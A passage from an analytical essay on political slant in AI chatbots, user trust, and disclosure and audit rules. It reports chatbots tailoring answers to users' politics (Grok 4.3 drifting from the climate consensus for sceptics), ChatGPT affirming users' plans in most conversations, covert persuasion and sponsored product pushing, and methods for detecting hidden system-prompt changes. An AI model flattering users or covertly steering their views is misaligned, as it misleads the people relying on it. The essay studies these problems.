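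Newer versions look different. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) compared liberals' and conservatives' approval of 1,600 AI answers, using 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people. On average, liberals approved more of every model's ordinary answers than conservatives did, except for Grok's, which leaned left on some issues and right on others. In the Post's audit, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though it still gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. On trans rights, it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's public stance. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention, which is plausible, but the match alone doesn't prove it.

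Timoneda compared saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 with conversations with Grok 4.3 from July. With answers that took no position scored as 5, the average on abortion barely changed, from 5.10 to 4.72. But among answers that took a side, Grok 3's leaned toward the user's politics, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3's no longer did so for liberals, who got answers scored between 3.9 and 4.7, while strong conservatives got an average of 0.83.

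The newer model, Grok 4.3, also shifted toward users' views on climate change, where the scientific consensus is well established. On a scale where 10 represents that consensus, it averaged 9.64 when given no information about the user and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Four of the other five models stayed within 0.2 points for users at both extremes.

These changes fit Musk's stated aims, but Timoneda points out that they may be a side effect of other training decisions. The comparison of versions was also not planned in advance and relied on one model as judge. Nobody can repeat the February half, because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

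Regular monitoring could at least catch a change when it happens. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose asking a chatbot the same questions at two different times and converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor measures how similar the two batches are on average, then shuffles answers between them many times. If hardly any shuffle produces batches as dissimilar as the real ones, something has probably changed:

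p = shuffles with similarity no higher than the real batches / all shuffles

The researchers tested this with Grok 4's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. The method detected all 37 cases in which the instructions differed and raised no false alarms in the 13 in which they were the same. It can't show who changed the instructions, why they did so, or which side the change favours, so someone still has to read the answers.

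### Suspicion aimed at the wrong thing

Readers judge slant reasonably well when they can compare several answers to a familiar question without seeing who wrote them. In everyday use, they see one answer with a famous name attached. That name affects how partisans respond to Grok's fact-checks, but it is only a rough guide to what any chatbot will write. It would have misled people about Grok in 2025, and they can't tell from it how an answer would have differed for another user.

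Much of the slant that auditors measured in 2026 lay in emphasis, sources and personalisation, which users can hardly see. For example, a Republican who distrusts ChatGPT because of Altman might ask it about a House race in Michigan. ChatGPT's memory may already have shifted the answer slightly toward the Republican side, which gives them less reason for suspicion than they think. A link to the Kalamazoo Beacon would give them more reason for suspicion, but they couldn't tell that from its name.

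## When discounting a chatbot makes users more accurate

Distrusting a chatbot makes users more accurate only if the answers they reject are wrong. To check this, researchers need to know what the user thought before asking, what the chatbot answered, and which answer was right.

### Taking corrections and resisting errors

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure calibrated reliance with two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names are uptake of right advice and resistance to wrong advice:

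uptake = times the user switches to the right answer / times the user starts wrong and the advice is right

resistance = times the user keeps the right answer / times the user starts right and the advice is wrong

A user who scores 1 on both measures accepts every correction from the AI and none of its errors. Questions where the user and the AI agree from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the advice.

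Schemmer and colleagues tried out the rates with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was right about 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers picked 16 reviews on which half of its verdicts were wrong. A typical set of 16 would have contained only about two errors, too few to measure how well each person resisted wrong advice. Other researchers use different measures, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes research on their validity as still limited.

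A loss of trust that affects all answers equally raises users' resistance to wrong answers but lowers their uptake of correct ones, so it makes them more accurate only if the chatbot is wrong in most of its disagreements with them. Suppose a user disagrees with a chatbot on 100 yes-or-no questions and gives way on 60% of them, whether or not the chatbot is right. Their uptake is 0.6 and their resistance is 0.4. After a political warning, they give way on only 40%, so uptake falls to 0.4 and resistance rises to 0.6. If the chatbot was right on 70 of the questions, the user now gets 46 right instead of 54. If it was right on only 30, they get 54 right instead of 46.

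Experiments on explanations show the same trade-off in reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised uptake more than explanations that only listed features, but lowered resistance compared with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with margins ranging from about 1% or less to 25% or more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations improved people's decisions about when to follow an AI by 2 to 4 percentage points overall. But the explanations changed how often people followed right and wrong advice by similar amounts, so there was no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

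Making users think before they accept advice has a similar drawback. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that features that do this, called "cognitive forcing functions", can reduce over-reliance but also increase under-reliance.

### How far suspicion should lower a belief

To improve both rates, a user has to discount some answers more than others. An invented example shows which ones. Suppose a chatbot affirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a user initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If the chatbot affirms the claim, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

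belief = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose the claim is one that the chatbot's sponsor wants people to believe, and the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot always affirms the sponsor's line. The chatbot would then affirm the claim with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93 if it is true, and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37 if it is false. An affirmation should therefore raise the user's belief only to

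belief = (0.5 × 0.93) / (0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 72%

If the chatbot contradicts the sponsor's line, the user can tell that it doesn't always affirm that line. The user can then give the answer full weight, and their belief in the claim should fall to 10%, as it would without any suspicion. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of suspicion.

| Chance that the chatbot always affirms the sponsor's line | Belief after it affirms the claim | Belief after it contradicts the claim |
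|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 83% | 10% |
| 30% | 72% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | Never happens |

The right discount therefore depends on the topic and on the direction of the answer. Answers on subjects in which the sponsor has no stake need no discount. A user who distrusted every answer equally would be somewhat protected from the sponsor's claims but would also dismiss the chatbot's most credible answers, those that go against its sponsor. DiGiuseppe and Robison's respondents seem to have done something like this, since the warnings made them resist ChatGPT whether or not its argument fitted the alleged bias.

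The example also shows how suspicion can grow without any evidence of dishonesty. A captured chatbot would always affirm this claim, while an honest one would affirm it half the time, so a single affirmation should raise the user's estimate that the chatbot is captured from 30% to 46%. If several of the sponsor's claims happen to be true, an honest chatbot will affirm most of them and look increasingly captured to a user who can't check the facts.

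Real users rarely know a chatbot's error rate or exactly what its sponsor wants. A slanted chatbot may also leave out information instead of affirming falsehoods, and the formula doesn't cover omissions.

### People who noticed a chatbot's bias

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, looked at whether people who notice a slant for themselves are less affected by it. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with different hidden instructions. Participants knew they would be using AI, but nobody mentioned bias to them.

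In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political topics, discussed each with the chatbot, and gave their opinions again. One topic was something conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. The other was something liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and 81% of first messages just asked what the topic was.

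The conservative chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans against the liberal topics. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it made the odds of a more conservative shift about four times as high. The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect on these topics beyond that of the neutral one, which also moved people in a liberal direction. On the conservative topics, Democrats moved in the direction of their chatbot's bias, and the liberal chatbot lowered Republicans' support. The conservative chatbot did not detectably raise Republicans' support, probably because it was already high.

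In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. The table shows how people changed their budgets, in percentage points, when the chatbot leaned against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
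| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Four of these changes differed significantly from the changes among people who used the neutral chatbot: education in both parties, veterans among Democrats and public safety among Republicans.

At the end, 54% of the people who had used a biased chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how far these people and the others moved in either task.

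Noticing bias may still help, despite this result. Each party had only about 50 people who noticed and 43 who didn't, split between two chatbots, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to notice bias. Participants who happened to get the most one-sided answers may have been the most likely to notice and to be swayed, which would hide any protection that noticing gave. The question about bias also came last, so some people may not have thought about bias until they read it.

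There is also a good reason noticing a chatbot's bias might not help much. Fisher and colleagues used a language model to classify the arguments in the budget conversations. The biased and neutral chatbots used similar persuasion techniques but stressed different things. The conservative one appealed to citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one appealed to a more equitable society. A participant who senses that a chatbot is conservative still hasn't heard the case for spending more on schools, so they can't tell how far to correct.

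Neither task had right answers, so moving toward the chatbot was not necessarily a mistake. The neutral chatbot's users provide a rough standard, since someone who corrected perfectly for a chatbot's bias would end up about where they did. But the neutral chatbot's effects weren't perfectly neutral, as the results on the liberal topics show.

Users who notice a chatbot steering them can sometimes tell where it is doing so. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, only 22.3% of people noticed that an unlabelled chatbot was pushing certain books, but on average 80.1% of the books these people named were sponsored. They could have discounted the chatbot's praise for those books and trusted it about the rest.

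General warnings don't seem to give people that ability. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI suggested biased ways to continue their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the AI's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people about the bias before and after the task, and "nothing helped". This matches the result of DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected warning. An autocomplete suggestion may also be harder to resist than an argument, because the person who accepts it is making the argument themselves.

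### When trust and behaviour part

Trust in a chatbot depends partly on things that have little to do with its accuracy, so falling trust is not a reliable sign that the chatbot is wrong. Maier and colleagues found that agreement is one of these things. Their participants trusted ChatGPT far more than a human adviser, though they gave similar amounts to charity after talking to either. ChatGPT affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The more an adviser seemed to agree with participants, the less manipulative they thought it was (a correlation of about −0.4 for both ChatGPT and humans). People could therefore be less suspicious of a slanted chatbot that agrees with them than of an accurate one that corrects them.

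The model also adapted its advice to the person. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the lottery prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but in conversations the sums it suggested averaged well under half. A Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" between donations after chatbot and human advice by about 5 to 1, which is moderate evidence. There is no correct amount to give to charity, though, so the experiment can't show whether ignoring the extra trust made anyone's decision better.

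People's reported reliance on an AI also only roughly predicts whether they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.43, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in following the AI. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less.

In everyday use, a chatbot can lose people's goodwill without having influenced them. The covert persuasion in Velez's eight-week experiment hardly changed anyone's views on a universal basic income, partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Yet participants in the covert-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and more persuasive than other participants did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their ratings of persuasiveness alone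 would have greatly overstated the chatbot's effect. Their lower willingness to keep using it was a reaction to slant over weeks rather than minutes, but it is a stated intention and may not match what they later did.

### When people check an answer

A user who can look up an answer doesn't need to decide how much to trust it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how well looking up answers works, using 199 people and six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and the researchers randomly varied which were right. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

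Participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right (their odds were multiplied by about 1.7 for each additional standard deviation of trust) and less likely to when it was wrong (about 0.7). Over all six questions, trust had no detectable relationship with accuracy. This is what one would expect if trusting people simply followed more of the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience with the questions may have affected the ratings.

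People also tried to judge which questions would be hard for the chatbot, but they weren't very good at it. When they thought a question was too difficult for it, they rejected both correct and incorrect answers more often, and became slightly less accurate overall. A user who discounts a chatbot on certain political topics could do just as badly if they choose the wrong topics.

Knowledge of chatbots was more useful. People who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong and not detectably less accurate when it was right, though their gain across all questions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Fisher and colleagues found a hint of a similar pattern, in that Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by biased chatbots on conservative topics. Both findings are correlations, and other differences between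 more and less knowledgeable people may explain them.

Whether people checked an answer depended on the person rather than on whether the answer was right. Of the participants, 82 opened a non-AI source for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Pyae's survey found no such link, but it relied on self-reports. In that survey, 67% agreed that they double-check before acting on an answer, and 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. Yazan and colleagues' browser records are better evidence of what people do, although participants knew about the browser extension and may have checked more because of it.

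Checking answers on ordinary websites had no detectable relationship with accuracy, while consulting another AI tool was linked to slightly more correct answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead, so searching would probably help more with easier questions. Sources on political questions often conflict or mislead too, as the Kalamazoo Beacon shows.

People may check less when mistakes have no consequences for them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to wrong AI advice stopped saying "I don't know" and answered more questions. Without a reward for accuracy, they were right only about a third as often as people who had no AI, so some must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. Paying participants for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more.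 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that over-reliance on automated advice appears to vary with accountability. Voters who are wrong about tax cuts face no personal penalty, so they have little reason to spend ten minutes checking.

### Protection or lost corrections

The evidence so far suggests that political warnings about a chatbot may protect people from manipulation, or may keep them from accepting true corrections. People readily follow wrong answers, including the mistaken fact-checks in He and colleagues' experiments. But in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued truthfully for the economists' consensus, and most of the persuasion that the warnings prevented was accurate correction.

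Which effect is larger depends on how often the chatbot is wrong when it disagrees with the user:

gain in accuracy = share of disagreements where the chatbot is wrong × fall in following wrong answers − share where it is right × fall in following right answers

Suppose a warning makes people 20 percentage points less likely to adopt a wrong answer and 10 points less likely to adopt a right one. Although the warning has twice the effect on wrong answers, it improves accuracy only if the chatbot is wrong in more than a third of its disagreements with users.

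The share of disagreements in which the chatbot is wrong depends on the user as well as the chatbot. If a chatbot gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and its errors are unrelated to the user's, someone who would get 70% right alone will disagree with it on 34% of questions. The chatbot will be wrong in only about a fifth of those disagreements, so the warning would make this person less accurate. For an expert who would get 95% right alone, the chatbot would be wrong in about two thirds of disagreements, so the same warning would help.

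These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why results from people with relevant training, such as the Indian health workers, may not apply to everyone else.

### An experiment that would decide

DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned the political warning, but no group in their study received wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned right and wrong answers but gave no political warning. An experiment would have to randomise both the warning and the accuracy of the answers to compare how often the warning leads users to reject wrong answers with how often it leads them to reject right ones.

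Participants would first answer factual questions with political implications, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Half would then read a warning that the chatbot favours the party they oppose. Everyone would see a mixture of right and wrong answers from the chatbot and answer again. Researchers could then compare how often people with and without the warning accept right answers (uptake) and reject wrong ones (resistance). If warnings mainly protect people, resistance should rise much more than uptake falls. If the two change by about the same amount, the warning has only made people less willing to change their answers, and whether that makes them more accurate depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

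The researchers should also vary whether an answer favours the out-party. People who followed the Bayesian example would trust answers less when they favoured the chatbot's supposed side and give full weight to the rest. A warning that made people reject both kinds of answer equally would be a poor guide, even if it happened to raise their scores.

Such a study would have to be large. If each person saw only one answer, detecting a difference in how a warning affects reliance on right and wrong answers would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Showing each person several right and wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues did, would reduce that number. The researchers would also have to correct the false answers afterwards, since people might otherwise continue to believe the convincing ones.

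A single session would still miss much of everyday reliance. Researchers could let participants look things up, switch to another chatbot or skip a question, and could have them answer again some weeks later, but the researchers would still be choosing what people ask about. In Velez's experiment, participants mostly chose what to ask about, and four in ten of those assigned to the persuasive chatbot never encountered its message.

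## Disclosure rules, bias audits and hidden influence

Suspecting political influence over a chatbot helps users only when the influence is real, and users can rarely find out for themselves who has shaped its answers. They depend on what companies and governments disclose, and on outsiders being able to check those disclosures. Recent EU and US rules require AI companies to disclose more about their chatbots, but users still can't count on learning that a government or an owner has changed the answers.

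### AI labels under EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. It doesn't require companies to reveal who owns or funds a chatbot or what instructions it has (European Commission, *Article 50*). Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry.

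According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one purpose of the notice is to help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. But honest and slanted chatbots carry the same notice, so it gives users no reason to trust one less than the other. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an identity label that followed the EU's own design made practically no difference to persuasion.

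Under the guidelines, which are not legally binding, one prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The guidelines call for reminders where users are more likely to be misled, with examples that include financial, legal and health advice but not politics.

The guidelines also require AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or handling correspondence, to disclose whom they are acting for. A campaign's agent that wrote to voters would therefore have to name the campaign. This may not make people much more resistant to persuasion, since the control group in the British experiment also knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, and the chatbot still persuaded them.

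Another part of Article 50 requires labels on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user doesn't count as published, so a slanted account of an election could reach millions of people in separate conversations without requiring this label. The chatbot would still carry the usual AI notice.

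### Political advertising rules as a model

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators borrow from the European Union's regulation on political advertising. That regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The table shows what a user would learn from each kind of notice if a party paid for a chatbot that argues for a rent-control bill.

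| Notice | What the user would learn |
|---|---|
| AI label under Article 50 | This is an AI |
| Additional notice for AI agents | It acts for the party |
| Political advertising notice | This is a political advertisement about the rent-control bill, and the party paid a stated sum for it |
| Intent disclosure | The chatbot has instructions to change the user's opinion, and these are the instructions |

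Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. But its definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means", so a court might apply the regulation to a chatbot that a party had paid for.

The regulation's main strength is that outsiders can check the notices. Publishers must keep them for seven years, and online advertisements go into a public repository. If national authorities demand a provider's records, the provider must normally supply them within eight working days, or within 48 hours in the last month before an election. Journalists, approved researchers, election observers, civil society groups and rival politicians can also request the information, usually for free.

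A repository can store a poster or a video, but a chatbot writes something different for each person. To cover chatbots, officials would need to store their instructions and a sample of their conversations. A chatbot could also easily drop the label when paraphrasing a labelled advertisement.

A more basic problem is that the regulation focuses on sponsors. When an owner biases a chatbot out of conviction, or a company does so to please a government, there may be no payment and no client. The regulation also exempts official public information unless it is designed to influence a vote or a law. A European version of America.gov that stopped discussing a past election would be hard to classify, since its managers could describe the silence as neutrality.

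### Bias rules for companies that sell to the US government

In July 2025 Trump signed the order on "woke AI", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. In a White House budget office memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply it. Their contracts must require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. An openly partisan chatbot might therefore comply more easily than one with a hidden slant.

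The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies must measure and disclose political bias. The OMB memo is weaker than the article suggests, because it leaves it up to each agency to request the most relevant information.

| Agencies must ask for | Agencies may also ask for |
|---|---|
| The company's rules on acceptable use | System prompts |
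| A summary of the model, its training data or the wider system | Results and methods of the company's bias tests |
| User guides | Details of training done outside the United States |
| A way for users to report biased answers | Changes made to comply with the rules of other governments |

The required summaries often include test scores, so some results on bias may reach agencies anyway. Vought also notes that chatbots for the public may justify agencies asking for more. But the memo doesn't require anyone to publish what the companies disclose. Someone using a federal chatbot couldn't find out what its supplier had told the agency about bias, or whether the agency had asked.

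The last item in the table lets an agency ask whether a company changed its model to satisfy China, the EU or California, but the list has no question about changes made for the US federal government. The government has little need to ask that when it is the buyer, but for many American users it is the most important question.

The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the rules ban no model and mainly require companies to supply information. But it adds that the US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its preferences can shape products that everyone uses. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies have begun to act on the memo, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its contracting staff in May. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless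 the budget office extends it.

### What companies publish about themselves

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

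That may produce better answers, but it also makes the document harder to enforce from outside. Auditors can count how often a model breaks a specific rule, but they might disagree about whether an answer on abortion respects human agency. The Model Spec also sets out OpenAI's intentions, so readers can't tell from it whether ChatGPT meets them or whether a government has asked for an exception.

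System prompts are closer to what users see. After Grok's posts about "white genocide", xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. In July 2025 outsiders could read a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and later see that xAI had removed it after the "MechaHitler" posts. But an owner's views can evidently influence answers without anyone writing an instruction. That same month the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians, although its prompt didn't tell it to.

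A company could also publish one prompt and use another. If auditors could run the same model with the published prompt, they could use Kröger and Barkett's test to compare its answers with the live chatbot's. The test raised no false alarms in 13 trials, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would have the same result about one time in 18. Even at a rate of 5%, a daily check would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so auditors would need to repeat the test after a suspicious result before accusing anyone.

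OpenAI and Anthropic also test their own models for political bias. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of it. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If only one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. Outsiders can't repeat this estimate, because only OpenAI can sample from all ChatGPT conversations.

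Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared chatbots' answers to matching requests from the left and the right. It rated Claude more even-handed than GPT-5 and slightly less even-handed than Google's Gemini, using Claude itself as the main judge. Anthropic published the test, so other researchers can repeat it with human judges from both parties.

### A government review that nobody outside can read

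In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department had also used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

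Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large AI companies had read it, while the government had largely left out open-source developers. Groups on both the left and the right called for its release.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework could allegedly hide corruption and manipulation of AI (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). No released document supports or refutes this allegation.

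The government then declined to produce key documents despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, including the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. They cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. Protect Democracy had also asked which "trusted partners" were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on.

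The framework probably concerns security. One of the withheld records is a draft order on AI security, and nothing released so far suggests that reviewers examine or change answers about politics. The secrecy is weak evidence of political influence, because the government might well withhold a plan that dealt only with security.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the framework lets officials influence political answers. If the government would certainly withhold such a plan, and would withhold a pure security plan with a probability of 90%, the refusal should raise the user's estimate only slightly:

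chance of political influence = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 11%

Publishing the text would have been more informative. If it had contained nothing about political answers, the user could have lowered the estimate well below 10%. Officials might still apply pressure informally, and a company that wants government contracts, as several did during the Pentagon dispute, may anticipate what officials would like without being told.

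An audit can't easily fill this gap. To measure the effect of a government review, auditors would need the model as it was before officials saw it, but they normally receive only the released version. They could compare that version with the company's previous model, but the two would differ in many other ways.

### Exposing manipulation or discrediting an accurate source

Disclosure has drawbacks, but the strongest argument for it is that people resist more when a notice states the chatbot's purpose. Without a notice, a campaign can hide that purpose, and users cannot allow for it.

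Politicians can use the same reaction against a chatbot that gives accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison call claims that a chatbot favours the other side "credibility attacks". In their experiment, these attacks made truthful corrections less effective among supporters of both parties. A politician whose claims about tax cuts fail a fact-check therefore has an incentive to call the fact-checker partisan, whether or not it is.

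DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that accurate chatbots could then benefit some parts of the political spectrum more than others. Supporters of the party whose leaders attacked chatbots most would receive the fewest corrections.

A true disclosure can do the same harm, since disclosure in the British experiment made people discount mostly accurate claims. Regulators therefore can't assume that true disclosures will make beliefs more accurate. But withholding a chatbot's purpose because its claims are true would let the campaign decide what users may know about the chatbot. Disclosure is easier to defend when the notice names a specific goal, because users then know which claims to discount.

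A government that tests chatbots for neutrality faces a similar problem. It has good reason to refuse partisan software for public services, and Vought's principles, as worded, apply equally to left and right. But the order's title mentions only "woke" bias, and the officials who apply the order serve a president who has accused AI of that bias. The memo also doesn't define a neutral answer or set a passing score. When a company changes an answer after an agency complains, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the change removed a slant or introduced one.

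*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how far governments can go in controlling verification. Russian state-backed projects such as "War on Fakes" use the language of fact-checking to endorse official claims and dismiss others as manipulation. Russian and Chinese chatbots avoid or censor politically sensitive subjects, and the Russian government has begun drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The American memo is much more limited because it applies only to what agencies buy and bans no model. The comparison still shows why a government's own certificate of neutrality would not reassure people who distrust that government.

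Asmolov suggests that AI should lay out competing interpretations and their assumptions instead of judging what is true. This would give a government fewer verdicts to control. The approach suits questions about values, such as the death penalty, better than questions with a known answer. Asmolov does not treat all claims as equally valid, but a chatbot that presented both sides of whether tax cuts pay for themselves could easily give the impression that they are. In He and colleagues' first experiment, people became more doubtful of true headlines when a bot failed to confirm them.

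### Audits that both parties could accept

An audit would be harder to dismiss as an attack if people from both parties took part in it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study suggests this is feasible, because Republicans and Democrats who read answers from unnamed chatbots largely agreed on which way the answers leaned. They disagreed more about how strong the slant was, so an auditor should publish each party's ratings as well as the average.

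Approval from both parties doesn't make an answer accurate. Of the 2,414 people DiGiuseppe and Robison first surveyed, 93% held at least one of the six economic misconceptions. A panel drawn from them might give a chatbot a lower rating for a correct answer about trade deficits. Auditors should therefore check factual answers against the best available evidence and use ratings from both parties for questions about values and emphasis. They would still face disagreements about which questions are factual and which concern values or emphasis.

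Auditors also need more access than companies usually give them. The Princeton researchers had to recruit ChatGPT users to find out how memory changed answers, and nobody can repeat Timoneda's February tests because xAI has withdrawn Grok 3. A law could require companies to keep old versions available to approved researchers, much as publishers must keep political advertising notices for seven years. Running old models costs money, and companies could reasonably object to sharing any that have security flaws.

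Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making disclosures binding and auditable, because a notice about a chatbot's purpose is only as reliable as the organisation that writes it. A company might have to file its chatbot's instructions, any paid promotion and any government request that affected political answers. Inspectors could compare these records with the live chatbot and fine the company for omissions. Requests involving national security might have to go to a court or a cross-party committee instead of the public. Such a system would make written requests riskier to hide, though it wouldn't detect a hint an official gave by telephone.

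Audit results might also correct mistaken suspicion. In Zhang and Rand's experiment, people revised their low opinion of the other party's competence after receiving feedback on it. Someone who learned that both parties' supporters had found a chatbot neutral on taxes might similarly stop discounting what it says about taxes. None of the experiments on political warnings tested this. Since vague warnings had little effect, a useful notice would probably have to name the topic and the direction of any slant, and it would have to stay current as the company updated the model.

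Most people will never read an audit, but an audit can still help them if it makes a company fix its chatbot. Auditors would also have to test the fix, since Grok's "MechaHitler" posts followed a hasty attempt to change the chatbot.
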